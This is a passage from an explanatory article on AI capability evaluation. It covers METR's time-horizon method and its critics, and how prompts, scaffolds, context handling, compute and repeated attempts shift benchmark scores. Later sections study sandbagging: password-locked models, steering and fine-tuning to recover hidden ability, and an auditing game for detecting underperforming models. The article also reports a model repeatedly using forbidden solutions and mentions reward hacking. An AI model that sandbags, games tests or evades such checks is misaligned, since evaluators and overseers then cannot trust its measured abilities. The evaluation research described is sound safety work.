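Critics objected to the small number of tasks before any model reached 16 hours. *How to game the METR plot* points out that during 2025 the best models' horizons rose from about one hour to four, a range in which the original suite had only 14 tasks. METR had made the topics of those tasks public, so a developer could raise its model's horizon by training on them. In a reply to *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, one of the method's creators conceded that a time horizon uses data inefficiently. The team had made roughly the fewest tasks that would give acceptable error bars, because good tasks are hard to produce.

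METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks in the enlarged suite that take eight hours or more. Even the measured times can understate a task's difficulty, because METR averages only the successful attempts. If one person finishes a task in six hours and three others give up, the task counts as six hours long, although it is harder than one that everybody finishes in six hours. METR sees a bias in the opposite direction, because its contractors start each task without background knowledge and so probably take longer than an expert who already knows the project.

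*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026), tested how much these uncertainties matter. Accounting for failed human attempts raised models' horizons by 28–47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical spread between people could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, because an error that multiplies all horizons by the same amount doesn't affect their growth rate. An error that varied with task length could affect it. For example, if METR assigned its strongest people to its hardest tasks, it would have underestimated the length of those tasks and therefore the recent growth in horizons. ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check this.

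The time a task takes humans may also be an uneven guide to how hard it is for models. Fithian (2026) reanalysed the results of 26 models on the 228 tasks in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Tasks of two minutes and tasks of 30 minutes were almost equally hard for models. Outside that range, difficulty rose roughly as METR assumes. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. This weakens comparisons between early and recent progress more than comparisons among recent models.

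### Software tasks and other work

A time horizon measured on software is limited direct evidence about other kinds of work. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied a similar method to other areas, including self-driving and the use of ordinary computer programs. It found similar exponential trends at very different levels, though much of the data was less reliable than METR's own software data. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. A long horizon in software is therefore weak evidence about laboratory biology, for example, and it would be hard to conclude that a model is harmless at hacking from a short horizon in another field.

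Even within software, METR's tasks are tidier than most jobs. They have clear instructions and a definite test of success, and they don't require consulting a colleague. METR found that models did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result instead of relying on automatic tests. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes how readers nonetheless share the chart as a sign that AI may soon replace a large proportion of office workers. One of the method's main authors complained in METR (2026) that many people overstate its precision and draw conclusions the evidence does not fully support.

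Records of real work inside OpenAI support the critics on how capable models are. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimated in November that the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. The curve for Mythos Preview gives about 81% and 71% at the midpoints of those ranges, even though OpenAI's figures are for October, five months after Mythos Preview appeared on METR's chart. The models and tasks differ, but the gap is large. The success rate in OpenAI's records also depended heavily on the kind of work. It was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

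### The 50% and 80% bars

Few people would hand important work to an assistant that fails half the time, so critics want horizons measured at a higher success rate. METR replies that a 99% horizon would require many more tasks, and that these would have to be very short. The curve for Mythos Preview, for example, reaches 99% at a task length of about four minutes, which is in the range where Fithian found human time to be a poor guide to difficulty. A few broken tasks would also ruin the measurement. METR also says that its 50% and 80% horizons have grown at very similar rates, and it expects the same trend at higher success rates.

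Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that this doesn't hold for real work. He says that at 80% success, the horizon on OpenAI's internal tasks grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. OpenAI's summary is consistent with rapid growth at 50% and slow growth at 80%. In March its agents completed 23% of the two-to-four-hour tasks and 13% of the four-to-eight-hour ones. Fitting METR's curve to the midpoints of the two ranges gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October, doubling roughly every five months. The 80% horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to 16. The 80% figures are very rough, because the fit uses only two ranges and both are far longer than 16 minutes, but they show how two people could disagree about whether the same agents had improved quickly.

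The required success rate depends on the decision. A company that wants to replace an engineer needs high reliability. For a safety test, even 50% may be too strict if an attacker can easily retry. So a low 80% horizon is a reason to doubt forecasts of automation, but not evidence that a model is safe.

### Why long tasks are scarce

The parts of a long task must depend on one another. METR would count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, since a thousand people could each solve one. It looks for work such as debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes a new fault that can be understood only by knowing the earlier ones. The task must also be self-contained and gradable by a program, which excludes many projects that take people weeks.

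Timing people on long tasks is expensive because they must be paid for every hour they work. To get three successful attempts at each of 50 tasks lasting 16 hours, METR would have to pay for 2,400 hours of skilled work, more than a year for one person. For 64-hour tasks, it would have to pay for 9,600 hours, or nearly five years. Failed attempts cost extra, and people are likely to fail more often as tasks get longer. Using expert estimates instead saves most of this money but brings back the uncertainty about human times.

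Running the model is quicker. METR's thousand or so runs should take about a day in theory, but broken infrastructure, faulty tasks and the review of suspected cheating mean they take at least one or two weeks. METR does not have the capacity to test every major release. In the summer of 2026, its tracker still listed GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 among the models without a published horizon.

New tasks also have a short useful life. If the best model has a horizon of 16 hours, a suite with tasks of up to 64 hours leaves room for two doublings. If each doubling takes four months, models would reach the end of the suite in eight months, and measuring the next two doublings would require tasks of up to 256 hours.

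METR released a new set of evaluations on 20 November 2026. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays an account in MIT Technology Review, reports that METR added more open-ended tasks and tasks estimated to take people far longer than those in the original suite. It also reports that some abilities were still improving exponentially, but that models were weaker at work requiring judgement than at programming. The full title of METR's own post, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The post includes an appendix of diagnostics for time horizons, the kind of check that Fithian had recommended a month earlier.

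## How tools, scaffolds and computing budgets change a score

The same model can get very different scores on the same tasks. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games. Elicitation is the work of getting a model to show its full ability on a task. The elicitation gap is the difference between a model's recorded score and the score it could reach with better elicitation.

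Testers can improve the prompt, the tools, the scaffold and the way the model keeps track of a long task. They can also give the model more computing power per attempt, allow it more attempts, or train it further. A poor choice in any of these can lower the score, and testers can't tell from the score alone that this has happened.

### Prompts

The prompt is the text a model receives at the start of a task. Leaving out the current date or an explanation of how a tool works can cause failures that one more sentence would prevent. Testers can also add worked examples or tell the model to reason step by step. These changes require no training, but each run costs more because the model reads or writes more text.

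A prompt that helps one model may not help another. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) compares four strategies on 15 customer-service tasks. The strategies differ only in a setting that controls, for example, whether the model sees worked examples. The best strategy beat the worst by three tasks for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and by four for OpenAI's GPT-4o. Using worked examples tied for the best result for Sonnet but gave the second-worst result for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. But chance alone could shift a result by about two tasks, so a test this small can only suggest such patterns.

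### Tools

A model that can run code or search the web often scores higher than one that can only write text. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview reports scores with and without tools on ScreenSpot-Pro, which tests whether a model can find tiny buttons and icons in screenshots of professional software. When the models could analyse the images with Python code, Claude Opus 4.6's score rose from 57.7% to 83.1% and Mythos Preview's from 79.5% to 92.8%.

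The tools removed 65% of Mythos Preview's mistakes and 60% of Opus 4.6's. Mythos Preview gained only 13 points, compared with 25 for Opus 4.6, mostly because it was already closer to the maximum score.

Testers have to build the tools, keep them working and guard against models misusing them. For instance, to stop models from looking up the answers to Humanity's Last Exam, Anthropic blocked a list of websites that discuss the questions and used another model to check the transcripts for copied answers.

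### Scaffolds

In a simple and common scaffold called ReAct, the model takes an action, receives the result and chooses the next action. Other scaffolds make the model write a plan first, or divide the work among several copies of the model.

*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) compared three scaffolds on five models. GAIA is a benchmark of questions that require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. The study used 139 of these questions, with three attempts at each. The scaffolds were a ReAct loop, a scaffold that plans before acting, and a scaffold with separate roles for planning, acting and rating the work. On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7 was right 56% of the time with ReAct and 84% with the separate roles.

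That figure excludes runs interrupted by a software fault between Anthropic's service and the test program. The fault mostly affected the two planning scaffolds. Counting those runs as failures halves the spread to 14 points. The true value probably lies in between, since some of the interrupted runs would have succeeded. The ReAct loop also had a web browser instead of a search tool, and no text editor, so part of the difference may come from the tools.

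Starace had predicted that more capable models would depend less on the scaffold. This was true of Anthropic's models on the easier questions, where the spread in scores across scaffolds was 25 points for Haiku 4.5, 13 for Sonnet 4.6 and 3 for Opus 4.7, but not on the harder ones, where the spreads were 26, 22 and 28 points. No scaffold suited every model. Planning first gave Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro its best result on the harder questions, 86%, but Haiku scored only 23% with it on the easier ones. ReAct, the simplest scaffold, averaged 22 tool calls per attempt on the harder questions, while the plan-first scaffold averaged about six.

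A new scaffold can also change how a result bears on safety. In Anthropic's kernel task, a model rewrites a low-level program to make it run faster. Claude Opus 4.6's best speed-up was 190-fold with the company's standard scaffold and 427-fold with an experimental one, according to the model's system card. Anthropic estimates that a skilled person would need about eight hours to reach 200-fold and 40 hours to reach 300-fold, so the experimental scaffold raised the model's result from the equivalent of about a day of human work to more than a working week. Anthropic concluded that there was "some capability overhang constrained by current tooling", and said its case for ruling out dangerous autonomy was weaker than for any earlier model.

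Both speed-ups are best results, not averages, so they show what the model can sometimes achieve. They also need careful checking, because Opus 4.6 repeatedly used forbidden solutions in two parts of a kernel-optimisation test. *Claude Opus 4.6*, a web page that summarises published results, lists a 399-fold speed-up for the later Mythos Preview, slightly less than Opus 4.6 had already achieved with the experimental scaffold.

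Public results on SWE-bench cover many more scaffolds, though under less controlled conditions. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) finds that when a model appears with several scaffolds, its best and worst scores typically differ by 15.6 percentage points, while the top thirty submissions are all within 8.8 points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet appears with nine scaffolds, and its scores range from 34% to 63%. Some of this variation reflects changes over time, since repeat submissions of the same model and scaffold differed by a median of 5.4 points.

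Switching scaffolds can raise one model's score and lower another's, so comparisons between models depend on which scaffold is used. On *ANCHOR* (2026), a benchmark of programming tasks, GPT-5.4-Mini scored 58.5% with a scaffold called OpenCode and 30.8% with another called Cline, but DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 10.5 points higher with Cline than with OpenCode.

How often scaffolds change the ranking of models seems to depend on the benchmark. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measures how closely model rankings agree across scaffolds, where 1 means full agreement. Agreement was 0.85 on CORE-Bench Hard, which tests whether models can reproduce published research, and 0.15 on OnlineMind2Web, which consists of tasks on websites. The second figure is very uncertain and could be as high as 0.58. Starace cites a study by Ndzomga (2026) in which rankings stayed stable across 33 scaffolds even though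 scores became harder to predict.

### Context length

A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. This limit, called the context window, is measured in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. On a long task, the record of past actions outgrows the window, and the scaffold must either delete old text or replace it with a summary (compaction). Writing summaries takes some computing, but deletion can remove information the model found earlier in the task.

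OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how the benchmark's standard harness affected GPT-5.6 Sol. After every move, the harness discarded the private reasoning that the model writes out before acting. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest moves. As a result, the model had to work out each game again at every turn. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and used compaction instead of deletion, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much text.

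ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a similar comparison on a set of games that is not fully public. Astra's best score was 62.7% in the Standard harness, where the model carries forward only the notes it selects. Its best score rose to 99.9% in the Provider Adapter harness, which retains the model's private reasoning and uses OpenAI's compaction.

### Computing per attempt

Many models have a setting for reasoning effort, which controls how much they think before acting. More effort usually costs more, and too little can make a model look less capable than it is. Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 show that the effect depends on the harness:

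| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Cost | Provider Adapter | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | $49,791 | 96.7% | $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5% | $38,166 | 98.0% | $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 |

In the Standard harness, the score ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% depending on the effort setting. In the Provider Adapter harness, it hardly changed, partly because every result was near the ceiling. The maximum setting was the cheapest in both harnesses, presumably because a model that works out how a game is played wastes fewer moves.

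Time limits can also hide ability. Terminal-Bench 2.0 has 89 tasks that a model carries out by typing commands into a computer. Mythos Preview scored 82.0% under the normal time limits. When Anthropic raised the limit to four hours, about four times the usual, the score rose to 92.1%. The second run also included corrections to ambiguous or badly specified tasks, so the extra time may explain only part of the ten-point gain. With the same two changes, GPT-5.4 rose from 68.3% to 75.3%. A time limit also penalises a model for running on a slow server.

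A larger computing budget doesn't always raise a model's score. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) reports that raising Claude Opus 4.5's budget from 8 million to 32 million tokens per task barely changed the model's time horizon.

An equal token budget can favour one model over another. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online, Opus 4.6 scored 83.7% using an average of 1.11 million tokens per task, while Mythos Preview scored 86.9% using 226,000. A cap of half a million tokens would probably have lowered Opus 4.6's score much more than Mythos Preview's.

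### Number of attempts

If a model succeeds at a task with probability $p$ on each attempt, its chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

With a 5% chance per attempt, this gives $1 - 0.95^{10} \approx 40\%$ for ten attempts and $1 - 0.95^{50} \approx 92\%$ for fifty.

| Chance per attempt | 10 attempts | 50 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 39% |
| 5% | 40% | 92% |
| 20% | 89% | over 99.9% |

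If a model succeeds at a task on 5% of attempts, a tester who runs the task once will probably see a failure, but a tester who runs it fifty times will very likely see at least one success. The extra attempts require more computing, since a success takes 20 attempts on average.

The formula assumes that attempts are independent, meaning that one failure doesn't make another more likely. This assumption often fails when testers apply the formula to an average over many tasks. If a model has a 50% chance on one task in ten and no chance on the others, its average is also 5%. Ten attempts at each task would then solve about 10% of the tasks, not the 40% the formula gives, and further attempts would add almost nothing. GPT-5's results on METR's tasks partly fit this pattern, since it always succeeded on some tasks and always failed on others of similar length.

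Repeated attempts also help only if someone can recognise a success. A hacker knows when a break-in has worked, and a computer can check a formal proof. Without such a check, a user with fifty answers has to pick one, and a random pick is still right only 5% of the time. Choosing the most common answer works only if the model's mistakes are so varied that no single wrong answer appears as often as the right one.

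Anthropic gave Opus 4.6 up to 30 attempts at each cybersecurity exercise. On Cybench, a public set of such exercises, the model succeeded in 93% of single attempts, and within 30 attempts it solved every exercise it was given. Anthropic notes that success after many attempts may be of little direct use to novices who need the model to do everything, but could still help experts.

### Fine-tuning and other gains after training

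Fine-tuning trains the model further, usually on far less data than the original training. It can teach a model to use an unfamiliar tool or make it stop refusing requests, and testers also use it to look for hidden ability. If they skip it, they may mistake a habit, such as refusing, for a lack of skill. Outside testers can fine-tune a model only if its developer gives them the necessary access.

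Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, put fine-tuning and other improvements on a single scale. For each technique, they estimated how much more computing a developer would need in training to get the same improvement. If a model trained with an amount of computing $C$ performs as well with the technique as a model trained with $C'$ does without it, the compute-equivalent gain is $C'/C$.

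Toolformer is a small language model that researchers fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It beat GPT-3 on several benchmarks, although GPT-3 took about 20 times as much computing to train. Learning to use tools therefore improved its scores on those benchmarks by more than a 20-fold increase in training computing would have.

| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | Fine-tuning cost, as a share of original training | Cost per use, compared with before |
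|---|---|---|---|
| Worked examples in the prompt | over 26 | none | 5 to 50 times |
| Instruction to reason step by step | over 9 | none | 10 times |
| Fine-tuning to use tools (Toolformer) | over 20 | about 0.1% | no change |
| Scaffold with planning and memory (LATS) | over 10 | none | about 80 times |
| Choosing the best of 100 answers with a trained checker | over 26 | about 0.05% | 200 times |

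Each gain applies to particular benchmarks and may be much smaller elsewhere. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments themselves and had little confidence in any single estimate. The estimates are also for models of that time. Developers have since trained models to reason before they answer, so newer models probably get much of the benefit of a step-by-step instruction without being given one.

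The low cost of these techniques matters for safety. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing used to train GPT-4 cost $50 million. Fine-tuning at 0.01% of that would cost $5,000, which many more people can afford. They therefore suggest a safety buffer, in which protective measures begin before a model reaches the level of capability considered dangerous.

### METR's 2024 guidelines and current practice

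In March 2024 METR, formerly called ARC Evals, tried to set a fixed procedure for elicitation. Its guidelines were meant to help testers estimate what a model could do with moderate further work, without doing all that work first. METR advised testers to start with basic fine-tuning and the best available scaffold, and to practise on separate development tasks before the real test.

Testers then had to read the failed attempts and separate spurious failures, which have a simple fix, from real ones. When a model's habits caused a spurious failure, an attentive person with no special expertise could recognise the mistake, and the model usually erred in the same direction each time. Testers had to correct spurious failures, including any that first appeared in the real test. They also had to make an honest effort to fix real failures, such as losing sight of the goal, on the development tasks,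 but any that came back in the real test counted.

Some failures fitted neither description, and METR called them tradeoffs. For example, a model that checks every step may run out of budget on a long task, but telling it to hurry could cause errors on another. Testers could correct these failures as they arose, or work on the most important ones beforehand and accept the rest.

The guidelines were also meant to keep testers from giving up too early. Testers were to declare that they knew of no easy way to improve the score dramatically, and ideally another team would later try to beat that score.

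Published tests from 2026 include several of these steps. Anthropic revises its prompts after studying failures and reports the best of 30 attempts on most of its research tasks. In its February 2026 comparison, METR found that its scoring code had rejected correct answers over extra spaces or line breaks, and it rescored those runs. But the effort is uneven. According to Starace, METR spent two to three weeks of engineering time tuning scaffolds for two models in its original time-horizon study, and less on the others. METR regarded the results as reasonable lower bounds.

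Anthropic also tried to allow for future improvements to the scaffold. It asked 16 of its technical staff whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher after three more months of work on scaffolds and tools. Five said it could or already did, but all five withdrew or qualified their answers when the company questioned them. Anthropic describes no follow-up with the 11 who said no, so the questioning could only reduce the number of positive answers.

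### Do evaluators' scaffolds lag behind commercial ones?

METR measures most time horizons with two general-purpose scaffolds, ReAct and Triframe. In Triframe, one copy of the model gives advice before each action, several others propose actions, and a third group rates the proposals. Anthropic and OpenAI have optimised their own programming scaffolds, Claude Code and Codex, for their own models. If those work much better than ReAct and Triframe, METR's time horizons are too short. One participant in *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, an online discussion, said the general consensus was that OpenAI's models do better in Codex than in other scaffolds.

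METR's direct comparison did not support this. It ran Opus 4.5 in both ReAct and Claude Code, and GPT-5 in both Triframe and Codex, then recalculated the time horizons on many random resamples of its data. Opus 4.5 had a longer time horizon with Claude Code than with ReAct in 50.7% of the samples. GPT-5 had a longer one with Codex than with Triframe in only 14.5%, which favours Triframe, METR's own scaffold, but is not statistically significant.

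The commercial scaffolds may have done poorly because people normally supervise them. GPT-5 in Codex ended many runs by offering further help, although no user was present. In one run, Opus 4.5 in Claude Code identified its solution as weak at the last step of its plan but submitted it anyway. METR acknowledged that its adaptation of the two products was still rough. It also thought GPT-5-Codex, a related OpenAI model, might do much better in Codex than GPT-5, but doubted that it would more than double the time horizon. Even a doubling would matter, since it equals about four months of progress at recent rates.

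Starace's results show that a scaffold that is good enough for one benchmark may be a poor choice for another. ReAct, which did as well as Claude Code on METR's tasks, was the worst of Starace's three scaffolds for Opus 4.7 on the harder GAIA questions. GAIA involves more web research and less programming than METR's tasks, and Starace's version of ReAct had different tools. Starace did not test any commercial scaffolds, so the results don't show that Claude Code would have done better.

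### Whose scaffold gives the fairer score?

OpenAI argues that testers should use the same settings as its products, which let models keep their private reasoning from one step to the next, as they were trained to do. ARC Prize uses a minimal harness to treat every company's model alike, and because it believes a true general intelligence should be able to solve the games with one. It now publishes scores from both setups and labels them.

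A common harness can still be unfair to one company's models if it deletes notes that they have learned to rely on more than other models have. But scores from different harnesses are easy to misread. OpenAI gave the 99.9% figure when it launched Astra. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including its own, compared this with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, which came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% in that harness, so the change of harness accounts for 37 of the 92 points between the two published numbers.

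The right scaffold depends on what the score is for. A customer who will use a model in Codex should look at its results in Codex. To compare the models themselves, *Agent Evaluation Reliability* recommends running all of them in several scaffolds and reporting how much the conclusions change. For a test of dangerous capabilities, the highest credible score matters most, because people who want to misuse a model will look for the scaffold that works best. The 2024 guidelines likewise told testers to use the highest-scoring version of the model and scaffold.

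Someone other than the model's developer may build that scaffold. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* claims that score for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 running in Strands Agents' harness, compared with 30.16% on the official leaderboard. The claim comes from the harness's maker, and an outside company can presumably run only the public games, so the two scores may not be comparable. If the claim is even roughly right, the leaderboard greatly understated what Opus 5 could do with software that anyone can download.

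## Whether elicitation can set an upper limit on capability

A rule-out test needs an upper limit on a model's ability, but elicitation supplies only the best result so far. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) defines a model as having a capability if some reasonable prompt, meaning one that doesn't supply the ability itself, makes it do the task well. Telling a model to translate like a professional is reasonable, but pasting a French–English dictionary into the prompt is not. To show that a model lacks a capability, testers would have to rule out every reasonable prompt. They can try only some of them, so a capability may stay hidden from the developer because nobody has found the prompt that works.

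### Limits on people and limits on new inputs

Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* distinguishes two kinds of upper limit. Human-bounding elicitation estimates the most that people could get out of a model by prompting it, building scaffolds or fine-tuning it. Generalization-bounding elicitation estimates how dangerously the model might behave on inputs that the test did not cover. For example, a programming model might write sound code in every test but insert security flaws in real use, when given a kind of input that the tests left out.

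In both cases the developer tests a substitute that should be at least as dangerous as what it replaces. A red team stands in for malicious users, and a model trained or prompted to be as harmful as possible stands in for one whose behaviour the developer doesn't trust.

A red team's results can set an upper limit on what people can do with a model if the team is at least as capable as the people it represents. Redwood Research gives the example of 100 full-time contractors, who probably outnumber the lone terrorists likely to misuse the model and are probably more skilled. Both groups can read the same published research on scaffolds, so the red team can keep up if it repeats its tests. The limit fails once a developer publishes the model's weights (the numbers that training produces) or someone steals them, because the red team would then have to match the entire research community for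 years. A hundred contractors would presumably not match a government's hackers either.

The upper limit is harder to establish for new inputs. One approach is to prompt a helpful-only model, a version without trained refusals. The developer must then have listed all the ways the model might underperform, and have reason to believe that helpful-only training removed most of them and that the rest are unlikely. Models refuse many kinds of dangerous task, so training on a sample of those tasks probably removes the refusals. Sandbagging confined to a few important tests could survive this training. Testers might still notice it if the model fails an easy task but passes harder ones, or if it falls well below the trend of earlier models. But these checks work only where testers can predict how good the model should be.

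The other approach is to fine-tune the model on the dangerous task itself, or on tasks like it. This sets a limit if three assumptions hold:

1. A model that underperforms on the test tasks also underperforms on the training tasks.
2. The training signal marks underperformance as worse than a full effort.
3. Training removes the underperformance that it penalises.

Suppose a developer trains a model on five of ten dangerous tasks, chosen at random, and tests it on the other five. If the model sandbags on only one of the ten, there is a 50% chance that it was never trained on that task. The second assumption fails when people can neither demonstrate a better performance nor recognise one. Models may also do best with methods that no human demonstrator would use. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, agents checked their scores about eight times as often as people did. The third assumption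 can fail if testers can obtain only a few demonstrations, or if they use reinforcement learning, which rewards good attempts and so can't strengthen a strategy that the model never tries.

### Password-locked models

Researchers can check these assumptions on models whose hidden abilities they know because they hid them. They train a password-locked model to answer well when the prompt contains a password and poorly when it doesn't. The password reveals the model's true score, and testers see how much of it they can recover without the password:

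$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{score after elicitation} - \text{locked score}}{\text{score with password} - \text{locked score}}$$

If a model scores 30% when locked and 80% with the password, a method that raises the score to 70% recovers 80% of the hidden ability.

In 2024, Greenblatt and colleagues introduced password-locked models, which imitated a much weaker model when the password was missing. On tasks with long answers, such as programming, fine-tuning on a single good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden ability. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, it took a few hundred examples, perhaps because the model learns less from a one-letter answer than from a complete solution. Fine-tuning on one group of problems also unlocked others, including some locked with different passwords.

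Poor demonstrations limit how much ability elicitation can reveal. When the demonstrations came from a weaker model, the locked models ended up better than that model but still short of their full ability, and more demonstrations of the same quality did not get them there. This matters for tests meant to rule out a dangerous capability, because a model may become better at a dangerous task than the best human demonstrators.

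*The Elicitation Game*, which Hofstätter and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2025, compared more methods against a stronger lock. This lock used circuit-breaking, which disrupts the model's internal activity when the password is missing. The researchers tried several kinds of prompting, including worked examples and prefilling, in which the tester writes the beginning of the model's answer. They also altered the model's internal activity as it ran (activation steering), fine-tuned it on correct answers, and trained it not to refuse.

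Prompting, but not steering, recovered the hidden ability of both kinds of model on multiple-choice questions about knowledge relevant to weapons of mass destruction. On programming problems, only the two forms of training worked against the stronger lock. Combining methods generally helped. *The Elicitation Game* recommends fine-tuning wherever testers have the access to do it. Fine-tuning probably did best because it changes the weights that produce the underperformance, whereas a prompt can only work around them. Training may also need few examples to instil a rule as simple as "don't underperform".

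### A second look at steering

Steering turned out to be better than that comparison suggested. Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, changed how the steering works. They record a model's internal state when it answers honestly and when it underperforms, and find the direction in which the two states differ. They then apply

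$$h \mapsto h - (h^{\top}v)\,v + t^{\star}v.$$

Here $h$ is the model's internal state, a long list of numbers, and $v$ is the direction, scaled to length one. The middle term removes the state's value along that direction, and the last term replaces it with $t^{\star}$, the usual value when the model answers honestly.

In one small model, the value was −28 when the model was locked and +68 when it was unlocked. Accuracy stayed low until the value passed roughly +30, then rose sharply. Setting the value to zero recovered only 26% of the hidden ability. Le and colleagues think that earlier attempts also failed because they pushed the state in the right direction but not far enough.

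The new method recovered 94–101% of the hidden ability in eleven password-locked models that the researchers trained, about as much as fine-tuning did. A figure above 100% means the model did slightly better than it did with its password. On three models released with *The Elicitation Game*, the method recovered 99%, 94% and 44%. It failed on circuit-broken models, which disrupted their internal activity again after each correction.

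The method needs two to five pairs of examples, each with one honest answer and one in which the model underperforms. Testers who have the password can easily produce these pairs, but testers facing a real sandbagger would have to find tasks on which it was making a full effort. The tasks need not be dangerous, since a direction found with school science questions also recovered hidden answers about weapons.

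Le and colleagues cite an argument by Che and colleagues (2025) that altering a model's weights or internal activity gives something closer to an upper estimate of its capability than prompting does. Such an estimate is useful for judging the risk from users who can only send prompts, but it is less reassuring about someone who has the weights and can alter them too.

### Success rates in detecting sandbagging

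Elicitation is meant to recover hidden ability, and detection is meant to establish whether the model was hiding any. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, tested detection as a contest. The organisers came from Britain's AI Security Institute, Anthropic and FAR.AI, a safety research organisation. A red team prepared five models, two of which sandbagged, and gave some of the five odd but harmless habits as distractions. A second team had 160 person-hours to identify the sandbaggers without training the models, then another 80 in which it could train them.

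| Model | Sandbagging? | Testers' estimate before training | After training | Final verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | On many tests | 25% | 96% | Right |
| Oak | On one test | 93% | 49% | Wrong |
| Maple | No | 91% | 49% | Right |
| Baobab | No | 92% | 92% | Wrong |
| Yew | No | 95% | 95% | Wrong |

The testers were right about one of the five models without training and two with it. After the first round, they considered Cedar the only model fit to deploy. The final count depends heavily on the scoring rules, which counted an estimate as correct only if it was at least 90% for a sandbagger or at most 50% for a harmless model. The testers gave both Oak and Maple 49%, which counted as wrong for one and right for the other. Five models are also too few to estimate a general success rate.

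Training was much better at recovering ability than at identifying sandbaggers. Training on a single correct demonstration from the relevant test restored full performance in both, though the testers ran out of time to try this on Oak and the organisers confirmed it later. This training raised Oak's score by about 35 points, while the password raised it by only 13, so the demonstration seems to have taught the model something new as well as uncovering existing ability. The same kind of training raised Baobab's score on the science questions of GPQA by 10 points, although Baobab was not sandbagging. Such an overestimate is acceptable to a tester who wants an upper limit, but it can lead a tester looking for sandbaggers to flag a model that isn't one.

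Demonstrations from other tests did not reveal Oak's sandbagging, which was limited to one test. The ten-task example has the same weakness, which is why Taylor and colleagues advise developers to train on examples from the test itself.

A model's true ability is usually unknown, so nobody can say how far a score falls below it. *Propensities Please* (2026) therefore examines instead whether a model would underperform if it had a reason to. It can show that a model has this tendency, but not that the tendency lowered the model's score on any particular test.

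### How far the stand-ins resemble a real sandbagger

Nearly all of this evidence comes from models that researchers caused to underperform. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) still describes two established ways to study sandbagging: instructing a model to underperform and training it to do so. A model that underperformed of its own accord might do so through a different mechanism.

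Taylor and colleagues expect real sandbaggers to be easier to catch than their trained models in some ways and harder in others. A real sandbagger might reason about its strategy in writing, where testers could read it, whereas their trained models had no need to. But a real sandbagger might also adapt to the testers' methods, and a password lock may be easier to undo with training than real sandbagging. They add that a model could underperform by accident, for instance when a developer tries to remove dangerous knowledge and only suppresses it.

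Redwood Research argues that close resemblance matters less if the same remedy works on many different kinds of underperformance. Results so far partly support this. Le and colleagues used reinforcement learning to produce a model that underperformed, without a password, whenever its instructions described a test, and their method recovered 99% of its hidden ability. However, the direction they had to correct differed between prompted, fine-tuned and reinforcement-trained sandbagging, and the method failed completely against circuit-breaking. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains on correct examples, has a better record. In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) built models whose skills stayed hidden under reinforcement learning, but fine-tuning on examples quickly recovered those skills.

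In all these successes, the researchers had correct examples to train on and already knew how well the model could perform. These conditions may not hold for a more capable model. No experiment of this kind can show that elicitation would recover an ability that nobody has seen the model use.

### Which way each error pushes the score

Sandbagging, evaluation awareness and reward hacking all distort measurements, but in different directions.

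| Source of error | Effect on a capability score |
|---|---|
| Sandbagging | Lowers it |
| Evaluation awareness | None by itself, but may lower or raise the score by changing how the model behaves |
| Reward hacking counted as success | Raises it |
| Reward hacking counted as failure | Lowers it if the model could have done the task honestly |

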